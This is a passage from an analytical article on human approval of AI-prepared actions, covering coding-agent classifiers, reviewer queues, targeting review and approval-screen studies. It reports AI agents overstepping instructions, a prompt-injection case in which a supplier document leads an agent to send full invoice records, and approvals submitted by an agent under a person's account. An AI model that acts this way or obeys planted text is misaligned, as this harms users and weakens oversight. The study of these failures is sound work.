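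OpenAI had introduced a similar, optional check for Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates its effect within OpenAI with 10,000 actions. The sandbox allows 9,280 of them without review. A separate AI agent reviews the other 720, each of which would otherwise have interrupted a user. It approves 713 and rejects seven. In four of those seven cases Codex finds a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stops and asks a person, so there are three interruptions instead of 720.

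This automated reviewer approves 99% of requests, compared with 97% for human users of Claude Code, yet it rejected 90.3% of test cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions. The test cases were artificial, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system does not guarantee security.

Automated checks do worse on real mistakes. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go too far, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (the pull request) may not realize that the agent could overwrite the project's history to do so. Users know what they meant, so a person who reads the command ought to do better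 than the classifier here.

Anthropic compiled those 52 cases partly from actions its employees had refused, so some people do stop dangerous commands at least some of the time. The company accepts that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and says it is "not a drop-in replacement" for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. Willison agrees that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the study.

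Experienced users seem to have been moving away from approving each action. According to an earlier Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They relied less on approving actions in advance and more on stopping the agent, which works only if they are watching and can react before the damage is done, and an agent can delete a file before anyone has read the command.

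Several customers Vorwerck interviewed still approve a few kinds of action manually. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses the classifier for all his coding but checks Claude's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health doesn't let the classifier approve emails or chat messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

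This advice assumes that people will read a few important requests much more carefully than hundreds of trivial ones. The only direct comparison here does not support that assumption, though it is plausible. In another group in Yan's experiment, a model screened the assistant's 18 actions and passed only 10 to the user, including all seven that went too far. These users still approved 46% of the seven, slightly more than the 40% approved by people who judged all 18 actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, however, so cutting them to ten may not have reduced fatigue much.

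## How much delay preparation removes

Preparing an action saves time in most of these cases, but few people have measured how much. The table shows which stages of delay became shorter in each case and which remained. "Claimed" means someone involved described the saving without publishing measurements.

| Case | Prepared in advance | Delay that shrank | Delay that remained | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
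| Nuclear strike options | Targets, weapons, legal review | Preparation, to almost nothing | Confirming the warning, briefing, deciding | Estimated |
| Security playbooks | Evidence and a ready-made containment step | Preparation | Reaching an analyst | One automatic response measured by its vendor; long waits for approval claimed |
| Maven Smart System | Target data and weapon options | Detection and preparation | Review, of unknown length | Claimed |
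| Lavender | Names of suspected militants | Preparation | About 20 seconds of review, then locating the man | Claimed by anonymous officers; the military disputes their account |
| Cockpit data link | A route ready to load | Typing and radio exchanges | Two pilots reading and checking | Claimed |
| Replies to patients | A draft message | Typing | Checking the draft against the patient's record | Measured, with inconsistent results |
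| Coding agents | Commands and edits | Writing them | Waiting for the user | Claimed; no approval times published |

Most of the remaining delay comes from reaching a person and waiting for them to decide.

### A time budget for one infected computer

Suppose monitoring software flags an infected office computer at night, and a senior analyst has to approve disconnecting it from the network. The invented figures below show the minutes spent on each stage.

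| Stage | By hand | Prepared by software | Prepared, no human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (D) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Preparation (P) | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Reaching the approver (N) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Review (R) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Transmission and execution (X) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 41 | 17 | 4 |

Preparation by software saves 24 minutes, more than half of the original delay. Even instant preparation would save only one more minute, so there is little reason to speed it up further.

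Reaching the analyst, who has to wake up, find a laptop and log in, takes ten of the remaining 17 minutes. Approving after five seconds instead of three minutes would save less than three minutes and lose most of the benefit of the review. Paying someone to be on call and at the screen within two minutes would save eight minutes without making the review any less careful.

### A pilot that sped up everything except approval

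A pilot at three financial institutions in 2018 produced a similar result with real measurements. Frick (2018) presented the findings for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (JHU/APL) in *IACD & FS ISAC Financial Pilot Results*. The institutions received *indicators of compromise*, signs of an attack such as an internet address that intruders are known to use. In a typical workflow, software looked up the address's reputation, searched 30 days of logs for connections to it and wrote a ticket. An analyst read the ticket and chose a response, and the software then blocked the address.

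| Stage | Manual process | Automated, with human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the indicator | 5 h 49 min | 1 min |
| Start the response | 4 h | 3 min |
| Block the threat and close the ticket | 10 min | 3 h 3 min |
| Total | 9 h 59 min | 3 h 7 min |

Automation cut the total time by more than two-thirds, but the last stage took 18 times as long as before. Frick attributes the increase to the requirement that a person approve and close out each indicator, which left indicators waiting in a queue for about three hours on average. The last stage grew from under 2% of the total time to 98%. Without the queue, the whole process would have taken about seven minutes.

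The last stage was probably quick in the manual process because the analyst who had investigated an indicator could block it straight away. Automation turned this stage into a handover to someone busy with other work. The slides don't separate waiting from reading, but reading one ticket takes far less than three hours, so nearly all of that time was presumably N.

A later pilot with four American states and a county removed the approval step for some threats. *Enabling Rapid Cyber Response*, a factsheet from CISA, the US government's cyber-security agency, reports that the average time from identifying an indicator to blocking it fell from three days to about three minutes. JHU/APL, which also worked on this pilot, reports that some preapproved responses in its earlier research took one second.

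The second pilot concentrated on easy cases, so comparing it with the first is not a fair test of responses with and without a person. It used a feed of "low regret" indicators, which agencies could block with near certainty of not disrupting their work. For instance, if nobody in an organization has ever connected to an address, blocking it is unlikely to break anything. CISA reports that up to 99% of genuine indicators qualified as low regret in earlier pilot work. Responses to these threats were authorized in advance, so analysts could spend their time on the few that remained.

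### How long people take to answer

The best data on how long software waits for a person come from coding agents, though they cover replies rather than approvals. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which members of their research lab, SyFI, used Claude Code and Codex for everyday work. In the version of the data on the project's website (SyFI, *TraceLab*), half of users' replies arrived within about 86 seconds. One in ten took longer than about 15 minutes, one in a hundred took more than 11 hours, and the longest took about 31 days.

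In the project's first release, Zhu and colleagues found a mean wait of 46.7 minutes but a median of only about 1.4, because a few very long absences dominate the average. A security team that measured its typical approval time could conclude that its approvals were fast enough and still miss an attack during a holiday.

These waits include reading the agent's last answer, thinking about what to ask next and taking breaks, so they are a poor measure of how long an approval takes. SyFI also calculated how much longer Codex's actions took than the work itself, which gives an upper limit on the time spent waiting for approval. The median difference was 0.16 seconds and the 99th percentile was 10.2 seconds. Nobody can read a command in 0.16 seconds, so most of these actions evidently ran without individual approval.

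Few direct measurements of approval times exist. Anthropic didn't publish how long its testers looked at the dangerous command. Frick's three hours is the most useful figure here, but it comes from one pilot.

### One reviewer and a growing queue

The time budget above covers one proposal. When many arrive, each may also have to wait for the reviewer to finish the others, which adds to N. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed architecture for controlling AI agents, uses standard queueing theory to estimate this wait. The model assumes that proposals arrive at random times and that review times vary randomly around an average. If λ is the number of proposals arriving per hour and μ the number that one reviewer can handle per hour, then

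average wait before review = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

A reviewer who takes three minutes per proposal can handle 20 an hour. If 15 proposals arrive per hour, the average wait is 15 / (20 × 5) = 0.15 hours, or 9 minutes.

| Proposals per hour | Average review | Share of time reviewing | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 min | 50% | 3 min |
| 15 | 3 min | 75% | 9 min |
| 19 | 3 min | 95% | 57 min |
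| 30 | 3 min | 100% | Grows without limit |
| 19 | 2 min | 63% | 3.5 min |
| 30 | 1 min | 50% | 1 min |

Going from 15 to 19 proposals an hour makes the wait more than six times as long. A reviewer can't use quiet minutes to review proposals that haven't arrived yet, and at 19 an hour has only about three spare minutes an hour to catch up after a burst of proposals or a difficult case. At 30 an hour, the backlog grows by ten every hour, so after an eight-hour shift 80 proposals would be waiting, which is four hours' work.

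If the analyst in the earlier example is already at a desk, the prepared response waits in a queue instead of waiting ten minutes for someone to reach them. It then takes 16 minutes in total when 15 proposals arrive an hour, and 64 minutes when 19 do, which is longer than the 41 minutes the response took by hand. The last stage of Frick's pilot similarly became slower than the manual version.

The waits depend on the assumptions. If every review took exactly three minutes, they would be half as long. A queue that started empty would take days to build up to an average wait of 57 minutes, so a reviewer who began each shift with no backlog would usually see shorter waits. But one intrusion can set off many alerts at once, which makes waits longer than if alerts arrived at random.

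Adding reviewers shortens the wait considerably. In the same model, a second reviewer sharing the queue cuts the wait at 19 proposals an hour from 57 minutes to under one. At 30 an hour, the wait with two reviewers is about four minutes. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) models teams of 6, 10 and 15 physicians and finds that larger teams delay fewer patients at any given workload, but that delays still rise sharply as each team approaches full capacity. Giving each target an hour of review on the first day of the war in Iran would likewise have taken more than 42 reviewers, because 42 would have been enough only if nobody was ever idle.

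Human reviewers also don't work at a constant speed. In *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009), the time a task takes depends on how busy the operator has been. A survey of later models, *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019), describes the resulting rule of giving operators a new task only while their workload is below a threshold. One person may therefore be unable to review twenty proposals an hour all day.

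Cummings and colleagues describe a simulation in which operators controlling Tomahawk cruise missiles performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared quickly or slowly. Other studies found a similar limit of about 16 aircraft for air traffic control.

### Why faster preparation encourages rubber-stamping

When people prepare proposals by hand, their slow pace keeps the reviewer from being overloaded. An analyst who needs 25 minutes per proposal can send at most 2.4 an hour, so producing 19 an hour takes about eight analysts working full time. Software that needs one minute per proposal could send 60 an hour if there were enough alerts. The reviewer then becomes the bottleneck unless the organization adds reviewers or limits the number of proposals.

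Reviewers then have a reason to hurry. At 19 proposals an hour, cutting each review from three minutes to two cuts the average wait from 57 minutes to 3.5. At 30 an hour, a reviewer who spends five seconds on each proposal needs only two and a half minutes an hour to clear them. The manager sees the backlog disappear, but the bad proposals that got through may go unnoticed for months, or forever.

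Even a diligent reviewer may have reason to check less carefully when the queue is long. Gupta and Srivastava (2022), in *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues*, model an operator, such as an airport luggage screener, who earns a larger reward for a careful check but is penalized for every item left waiting. As the queue grows, the best policy changes from careful checks to normal ones, and eventually to skipping items. Under that policy, operators who are already tired rest before they start skipping.

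This mathematical model includes no measurements of real screeners, and its result depends on the penalty for waiting. But many organizations impose a similar penalty, as when Israeli officers' superiors shouted for more targets. Gupta and Srivastava say that a designer should ideally control the arrival rate so that skipping is never the best choice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or bringing in more reviewers.

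Reviewers can also hand approval to software. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a startup with a three-person engineering team that began requiring someone other than the author to approve each code change. Over the same period, coding agents helped the team increase its merged changes from about 45 to 129 a week, and the median time from opening a change to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours. Manji doesn't attribute the delay to the approval rule, because the testing process and the mix of work changed in the same weeks.

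After the rule came in, the account of Manji, the technical lead, approved 86 changes, and an AI agent submitted every approval. In the final two weeks, 71 of 263 changes to the main code (27%) had no other valid approval. Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to agents, but kept no record of which. The case shows that a team can satisfy an approval rule at high speed without anyone being able to tell how often a person decided, though it doesn't prove that the workload caused the delegation.

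### Deadlines that leave no room for a person

When the approver is already at the console and the threat is seconds away, reaching the approver faster is no longer the best way to save time. In a hypothetical missile defence, detection takes 2 seconds, preparation 1, review 20 and execution 2. Any large saving has to come from review, which takes 20 of the 25 seconds. If the missile arrives in 15 seconds, the operator has 10 seconds to review, half the time a proper check needs.

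To put this more generally, let τ be the time after which the action comes too late, and R* the shortest review that still catches enough bad proposals to be worth having. A human release fits only if

D + P + N + R* + X ≤ τ

An automatic response needs only D + P + X ≤ τ. If R* is three minutes for the infected computer, a prepared response with human approval meets any deadline of 17 minutes or more, and an automatic response meets any deadline of 4 minutes or more. Removing the analyst therefore helps only when the deadline is at least 4 minutes but less than 17.

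This weakens a common argument for removing approval. CrowdStrike reports an average breakout time of 29 minutes, which leaves the prepared response 12 minutes to spare if the monitoring software notices the intruder at once. The fastest breakout, at 27 seconds, is too quick even for the automatic response, though an automatic system might still stop that intruder from reaching a third computer. The case for removing the analyst therefore rests mainly on attacks that are too fast for the prepared response but slow enough for the automatic one. A company would need to know how many of those it faces, and whether getting an analyst to the screen faster would deal with them more cheaply.

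An average wait that meets the deadline isn't enough either. Besanson gives the example of a purchasing agent that must get approval for any order of €50,000 or more, with automatic refusal if nobody answers within ten minutes. At 15 requests an hour and three minutes per review, the average wait is 9 minutes, which seems to fit. But in the same queueing model, the share of requests that wait longer than t hours is

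(λ/μ)e^(−(μ − λ)t)

which comes to about a third for a ten-minute wait. At 19 requests an hour, it is four in five. Besanson would refuse any action that no person can review in time, since letting it through would make the approval meaningless whenever the reviewer was busy. This works well for a purchase order, which the company can usually submit again, but isolating an infected computer needs either a faster reviewer or a rule agreed in advance.

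R* is the hardest of these quantities to find, and none of the studies described so far establishes it. Researchers could run seeded tests under several time limits and look for where the catch rate drops. The catch rate might be low even with plenty of time, as it was for the physicians who checked drafted replies.

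## How to design a release that remains a decision

Extra time alone doesn't guarantee a careful review. Designers can also change how often reviewers receive approval requests, what those requests show and what reviewers must do before an action runs.

### Fewer prompts, sorted by reversibility and reach

The approval gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts an agent's actions before anyone sees them. It blocks whatever is on a forbidden list, runs whatever is on a safe list and asks a person about the rest. The sorting depends on whether someone could undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. A simple version, using the number of people or machines affected as a measure of damage, might look like this:

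| | Affects one person or machine | Affects many |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Run it and tell someone | One reviewer |
| Hard to undo | One reviewer | Two reviewers with separate evidence |

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for customers of Amazon's cloud service, similarly lets agents read data freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and recommends stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It also advises against having a language model sort requests by risk if it reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because an attacker could hide text there that makes the model rate a dangerous request as harmless.

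Sorting errors can let dangerous actions skip review. Yan had a language model sort software tools by what they could do, then simulated banning each kind of action. Because of the model's sorting errors, the bans missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

Letting users write the rules worked badly in Yan's main experiment. Thirty-five participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Their rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked only 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 60% among people who judged every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were shown. Including the time spent writing rules, they finished about 13 seconds sooner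 on average than the other group, which took 142 seconds, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Of these remedies, only sorting should reduce a reviewer's workload, which matters a lot when a queue is nearly full. But neither Yan's rule-writers nor the group whose prompts a model had screened judged the remaining requests more carefully.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

A plan replaces many small requests with one larger one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. Some participants could edit the plan before the assistant started, some could step in while it was working, and others could do both or neither.

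In the study by He and colleagues, editing repaired some faulty plans but made some good ones worse. Taking part in the planning also didn't make people's trust match the plan's quality. The researchers suspect that the plans were too plausible, since even the wrong ones were clear and well organized. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice" and left no room for improvement.

Of 717 tasks that began with a top-rated plan, 235 (33%) still ended in a wrong result, usually because the assistant filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action. In one travel task, the plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people step in during execution raised the success rate on that task from 6% to 23%.

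Agents have improved greatly since then, so the 33% figure is out of date. But a sensible plan can still be carried out wrongly, as when the plan is to "delete old branches" and the command deletes the wrong ones. One answer is to have software compare each action with the approved plan and ask the user again when the agent departs from it. Reading a plan takes longer than reading a command, but the user does it only once.

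### Showing the evidence

A reviewer sometimes can't judge a request from the request alone. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's document contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the full invoice records into report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a careful reviewer who sees only this request would probably say yes.

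*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens for requests like this one. Each of the 80 volunteers, 20 per screen, made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The plainest screen described only the next action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth combined the facts from that log into a short statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and linked to the supporting entries.

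| Screen | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| Instructions and linked summary | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Whether the summary helped more than the log is uncertain. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer bad requests with the summary than with the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They also decided about five seconds faster with the summary. It gave no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30 bad requests.

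Whether the gain justifies the delay depends on how common bad requests are. The linked summary took 17 seconds longer than the plain description. In the experiment, where half the requests were bad, each extra bad request caught took about two minutes of extra reading. If only one request in a hundred were bad and people caught the same share, each extra catch would take about 90 minutes of reading and 19 more refusals of good requests. That would be worthwhile to prevent the loss of a company's database, but not to prevent a clumsy edit. Reviewers would also probably catch a smaller share when bad requests were rare, so each extra catch would require even more reading and more refusals.

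The summary has to come from a reliable source. Hossain and colleagues built theirs from a recorder's log of the agent's actions, rather than from the agent's own account, and had it flag missing evidence. In a separate test, their software detected 89.2% of violations, so a reviewer would get no useful warning for about one violation in nine. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attackers to craft harmless-looking summaries for tired reviewers.

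More text does not necessarily help people check a proposed action. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people returning to an agent's long log thought it cumbersome, and several checked only the final result. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For a proposed strike, a dated photograph of the building would make checking easier than a page on how the software ranked it.

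A reviewer also needs options besides yes and no. Amazon's agent software has a mode called return of control, in which the application receives the proposed action and can change its details before running it. An analyst could use this to lock one user's account instead of isolating a whole computer.

### Questions that a reviewer must answer

A *cognitive forcing function* makes people think before they accept a machine's advice, for example by asking for their own judgment first. *AI Watchdog* reports that such designs have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have in simple one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which none of three forcing designs reduced the bias.

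In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested requiring people to answer questions about AI plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, three of which had a planted error in the plan. After reading the plan and the resulting draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind at least one step, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a control group had no questions.

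Participants who examined assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than those who answered "what if" questions, but not clearly fewer than the control group. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumption questions were associated with 55% lower odds of accurate feedback than no questions. That conflicts with the paper's main finding that these questions reduced overreliance the most. Participants rated the two sets of questions together as the most helpful, although using both didn't produce the best results.

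This experiment doesn't justify adding delay, because it doesn't show whether accuracy rose compared with asking nothing. It might be better to ask a question that the reviewer can answer only by checking the evidence that matters, such as "What is the date of the newest image of this building?" A reviewer who has to write "2013" may notice the problem. This is a guess, and someone should test it against a screen that simply displays the date in large type.

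Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide to building approval steps, argues instead that a proposal isn't specific enough if reviewers have to type a computer's name themselves. Filling in the name automatically saves time and prevents typing errors, but Olson's pilots knew less about their aircraft when clearances loaded automatically. Asking reviewers to type one critical value and filling in the rest might keep some of the benefits of both approaches.

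### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch a share c of bad proposals, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch

1 − (1 − c)²

By this calculation, two people as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's coding study, who each caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, would together catch about 25%.

Even 25% is optimistic, because reviewers who see the same screen tend to miss the same things. If the second person caught only 5% of what the first had missed, the pair would catch about 18%. If both always missed the same commands, the second person would add nothing. Reviews of the school at Minab failed in this way, since officers kept confirming the site without correcting the same outdated record.

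A second reviewer is more useful when given different evidence from the first, such as a recent image instead of a database entry. Hiding the first reviewer's answer until the second has decided should also help, so that neither can rely on the other.

Requiring a second review can cause long delays. If two people split 19 proposals an hour and each review takes three minutes, the average wait is under a minute. If both must review every proposal, each is busy 95% of the time and the average wait rises to about an hour. Organizations that can't double their staff should reserve second reviews for a few high-stakes actions.

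### An expiry time and a fresh check

A prepared action needs one time limit on how long the request waits for an answer and another on how long an approval stays valid before the action runs. The second limit matters because circumstances can change after approval. In Gaza, the air force bombed a house seven hours after the strike was approved.

The limit should depend on how fast the facts change. If they change at random at an average rate h, the chance that an approval has gone stale after time t is

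1 − e^(−ht)

If a man leaves a house once every ten hours on average, the chance that he has left is about 5% after half an hour and about 50% after seven hours. For a building with a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing its use each year, seven hours makes no practical difference, but ten years does.

When an approval expires, the system can ask again or check the facts automatically. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes software for AI agents that operate a computer by clicking. Just before the click, the software compares the current screen with the one the agent saw when it chose the action, checking, for instance, whether a new window now covers the button. In an experiment in *EnvOS* (2026), some facts changed without notice while an agent was working. The agent succeeded in all ten runs with a refreshed review step and in none of the ten without one. The experiment tested an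 AI model, so it doesn't show that people would also notice the change, but it does show the value of putting current facts on the final screen.

Hossain and colleagues would also tie an approval to the exact action. If the file or the recipient changes after the reviewer approves it, the software has to check again. These checks usually take only seconds, but they help only if the software uses an up-to-date source, since rereading an outdated database would confirm the same mistake.

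### Cancel, escalate or act

If nobody answers in time, the system can cancel the action, pass the request to someone else or go ahead. Elastic tells designers never to treat silence as approval. A workflow built with the pause step in its guide waits forever unless the author sets a time limit. AWS recommends escalating to other reviewers or to management, or falling back to a safe option, typically blocking the action.

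Blocking isn't always safe, however. Let q be the chance that the proposal is right, H the harm from delaying a right action, and W the harm from carrying out a wrong one. Acting without an answer does less harm on average when

q > W / (W + H)

Suppose wrongly isolating an office computer keeps one employee from working for a morning, and leaving an intruder on it overnight does 20 times as much harm. The system should then isolate the computer if the chance that there is an intruder exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. For a strike on a fixed building, a mistake might kill a hundred people, while waiting usually means striking a day later. If the mistake is 1,000 times as harmful as the delay, the proposal would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time. These ratios are invented, but software with the 99% precision that Microsoft reports for its containment actions would easily meet the first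 threshold but not the second.

| Default | Isolating an office computer | Striking a building |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | An intruder may spread overnight | Planners can propose the target again |
| Escalate | Takes a few minutes and may reach someone awake | Useful if the next officer has the evidence and the authority |
| Act | One person loses access until someone reverses it | People may die in a strike that nobody approved |

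For the office computer, the best default is to escalate the request for a few minutes and then isolate the computer, with a notice to the analyst and an easy way to undo it. Servers that run a hospital or a payroll should have a different rule. For the strike, the request should expire, and planners should have to submit a new one with current evidence. Delay is riskier when the target is a moving missile launcher, but a wrong strike still can't be undone.

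If the system isolates the computer on a timeout, the log should record who set that rule and that nobody reviewed the individual case.

### Routine seeded tests

A company could run seeded tests all year instead of once. It would collect bad proposals from past incidents, change the details and mix one into every hundred or so real requests. Software would make sure approving a planted request did nothing. The reviewer would learn the result straight away, and the company would record how often reviewers refused good proposals.

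Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people before their main experiment and found that they could describe times when they had checked an agent less carefully, but might not recognize such a lapse as it happened. This is a reason not to rely on reviewers' own impressions of how carefully they are checking.

Small tests give imprecise answers. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted proposals, the observed rate is 80%, and the usual 95% margin is

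1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.18

or 18 percentage points either way. The reviewer's true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 98%. This formula is rough for such a small sample, and a more suitable one, the Wilson interval, gives about 58% to 92%.

| Planted proposals | Margin at an 80% catch rate | Time at one per working day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 points | One month |
| 62 | 10 points | Three months |
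| 246 | 5 points | One year |

A month of results is not enough for a manager to rank two colleagues, but pooling results across a team of 12 could give a fairly precise figure for the whole team in that time. One planted proposal a day adds one three-minute review to each reviewer's day.

Elastic suggests six measures for deciding whether a workflow can run without approval, including the share of proposals that reviewers accept, how long they take to answer and how often someone has to reverse an action. These are useful for judging the software, but they can't replace a seeded test of the reviewers.

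Reviewers may learn to recognize planted proposals, especially if they all resemble last year's accidents. In a hospital, a false draft must never reach a patient. An army should plant false targets only in exercises, because other units might act on one in a real operation.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

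The Act's high-risk category includes AI for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. An ordinary coding agent or office-security playbook would usually fall outside that category, and the Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies first needed technical standards to turn the legal requirements into working procedures. Those standards could specify how to test whether oversight is effective, which the law's article on oversight doesn't.

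The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing, and switch its functions on and off. The directive also contains something close to an expiry rule. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get new input from an operator.

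The directive covers weapons with autonomous functions, but not cyber operations or systems that aren't weapons. Software like Maven, which recommends targets for people to strike with other equipment, may therefore fall partly or wholly outside it. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons don't. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, this category roughly matches weapons with a human in the loop. Developers can therefore avoid the senior review by including a human release, which gives them an incentive to include one even if it is only nominal.

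Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the directive for leaving its central phrase as ambiguous as in the 2012 version. A US Senate committee tried to make it more specific in a draft defence bill finished on 10 June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would write the review process into law and require weapons to have a way to stop an attack, enough monitoring data for operators, and records of how they selected targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

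These changes would be worthwhile, and the near-miss database could supply material for seeded tests. But as with Article 14, an organization could satisfy the wording without showing that its reviewers catch bad proposals.

### Whether a weak release is worth having

Even a poor approval step stops some errors, which is one argument for keeping it. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, people who catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones will stop one or two in every 1,000 commands. At 16 seconds each, the median for the plainest screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reading 1,000 commands takes about four and a half hours, or more than three hours for each dangerous command stopped. That time may be worth spending when a mistake could be catastrophic and no better check exists. People are also likely to stop absurd proposals more often than subtle ones, as when officers in 1980 saw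 a missile count that made no sense.

An approval step also makes someone responsible. A named officer who may have to explain a decision has a reason to ask questions and the standing to refuse. People may also prepare proposals more carefully if they expect someone to read them.

The counterargument is that the approver may get the blame without having had any real control. B., the Israeli officer who described himself as a stamp of approval, could in principle have refused any target, but he had neither the time nor the evidence to find most of the errors. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace the people who have to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). As targeting gets faster, more officers will be in B.'s position.

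Logs make this worse. Yan's participants who wrote their own rules approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, so an investigator reading the records would blame them for nearly all of those actions. These participants also reported feeling as much in control as the others did, which suggests that people may accept such a role without noticing how little they prevent.

A weak release can also discourage better safeguards. A manager who can point to a human approval has less reason to pay for fresh satellite images or a second sensor. A regulator may also stop asking questions once someone has signed the form.

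On balance, a weak release is worth keeping where a mistake would be grave and the delay is tolerable, provided nobody treats it as the main protection. Blame should depend on how much control the approver had: whether they had time to check, current evidence, a realistic alternative and the freedom to refuse without punishment. The Cove, an Australian Army website, has published draft procedures for units that use AI targeting, because formal doctrine does not yet include any. Such procedures could require a commander who sets a daily quota of targets to sign for the review time it leaves for each target. If the quota leaves 20 seconds per target, the commander would share responsibility for the errors that a 20-second check can't catch.
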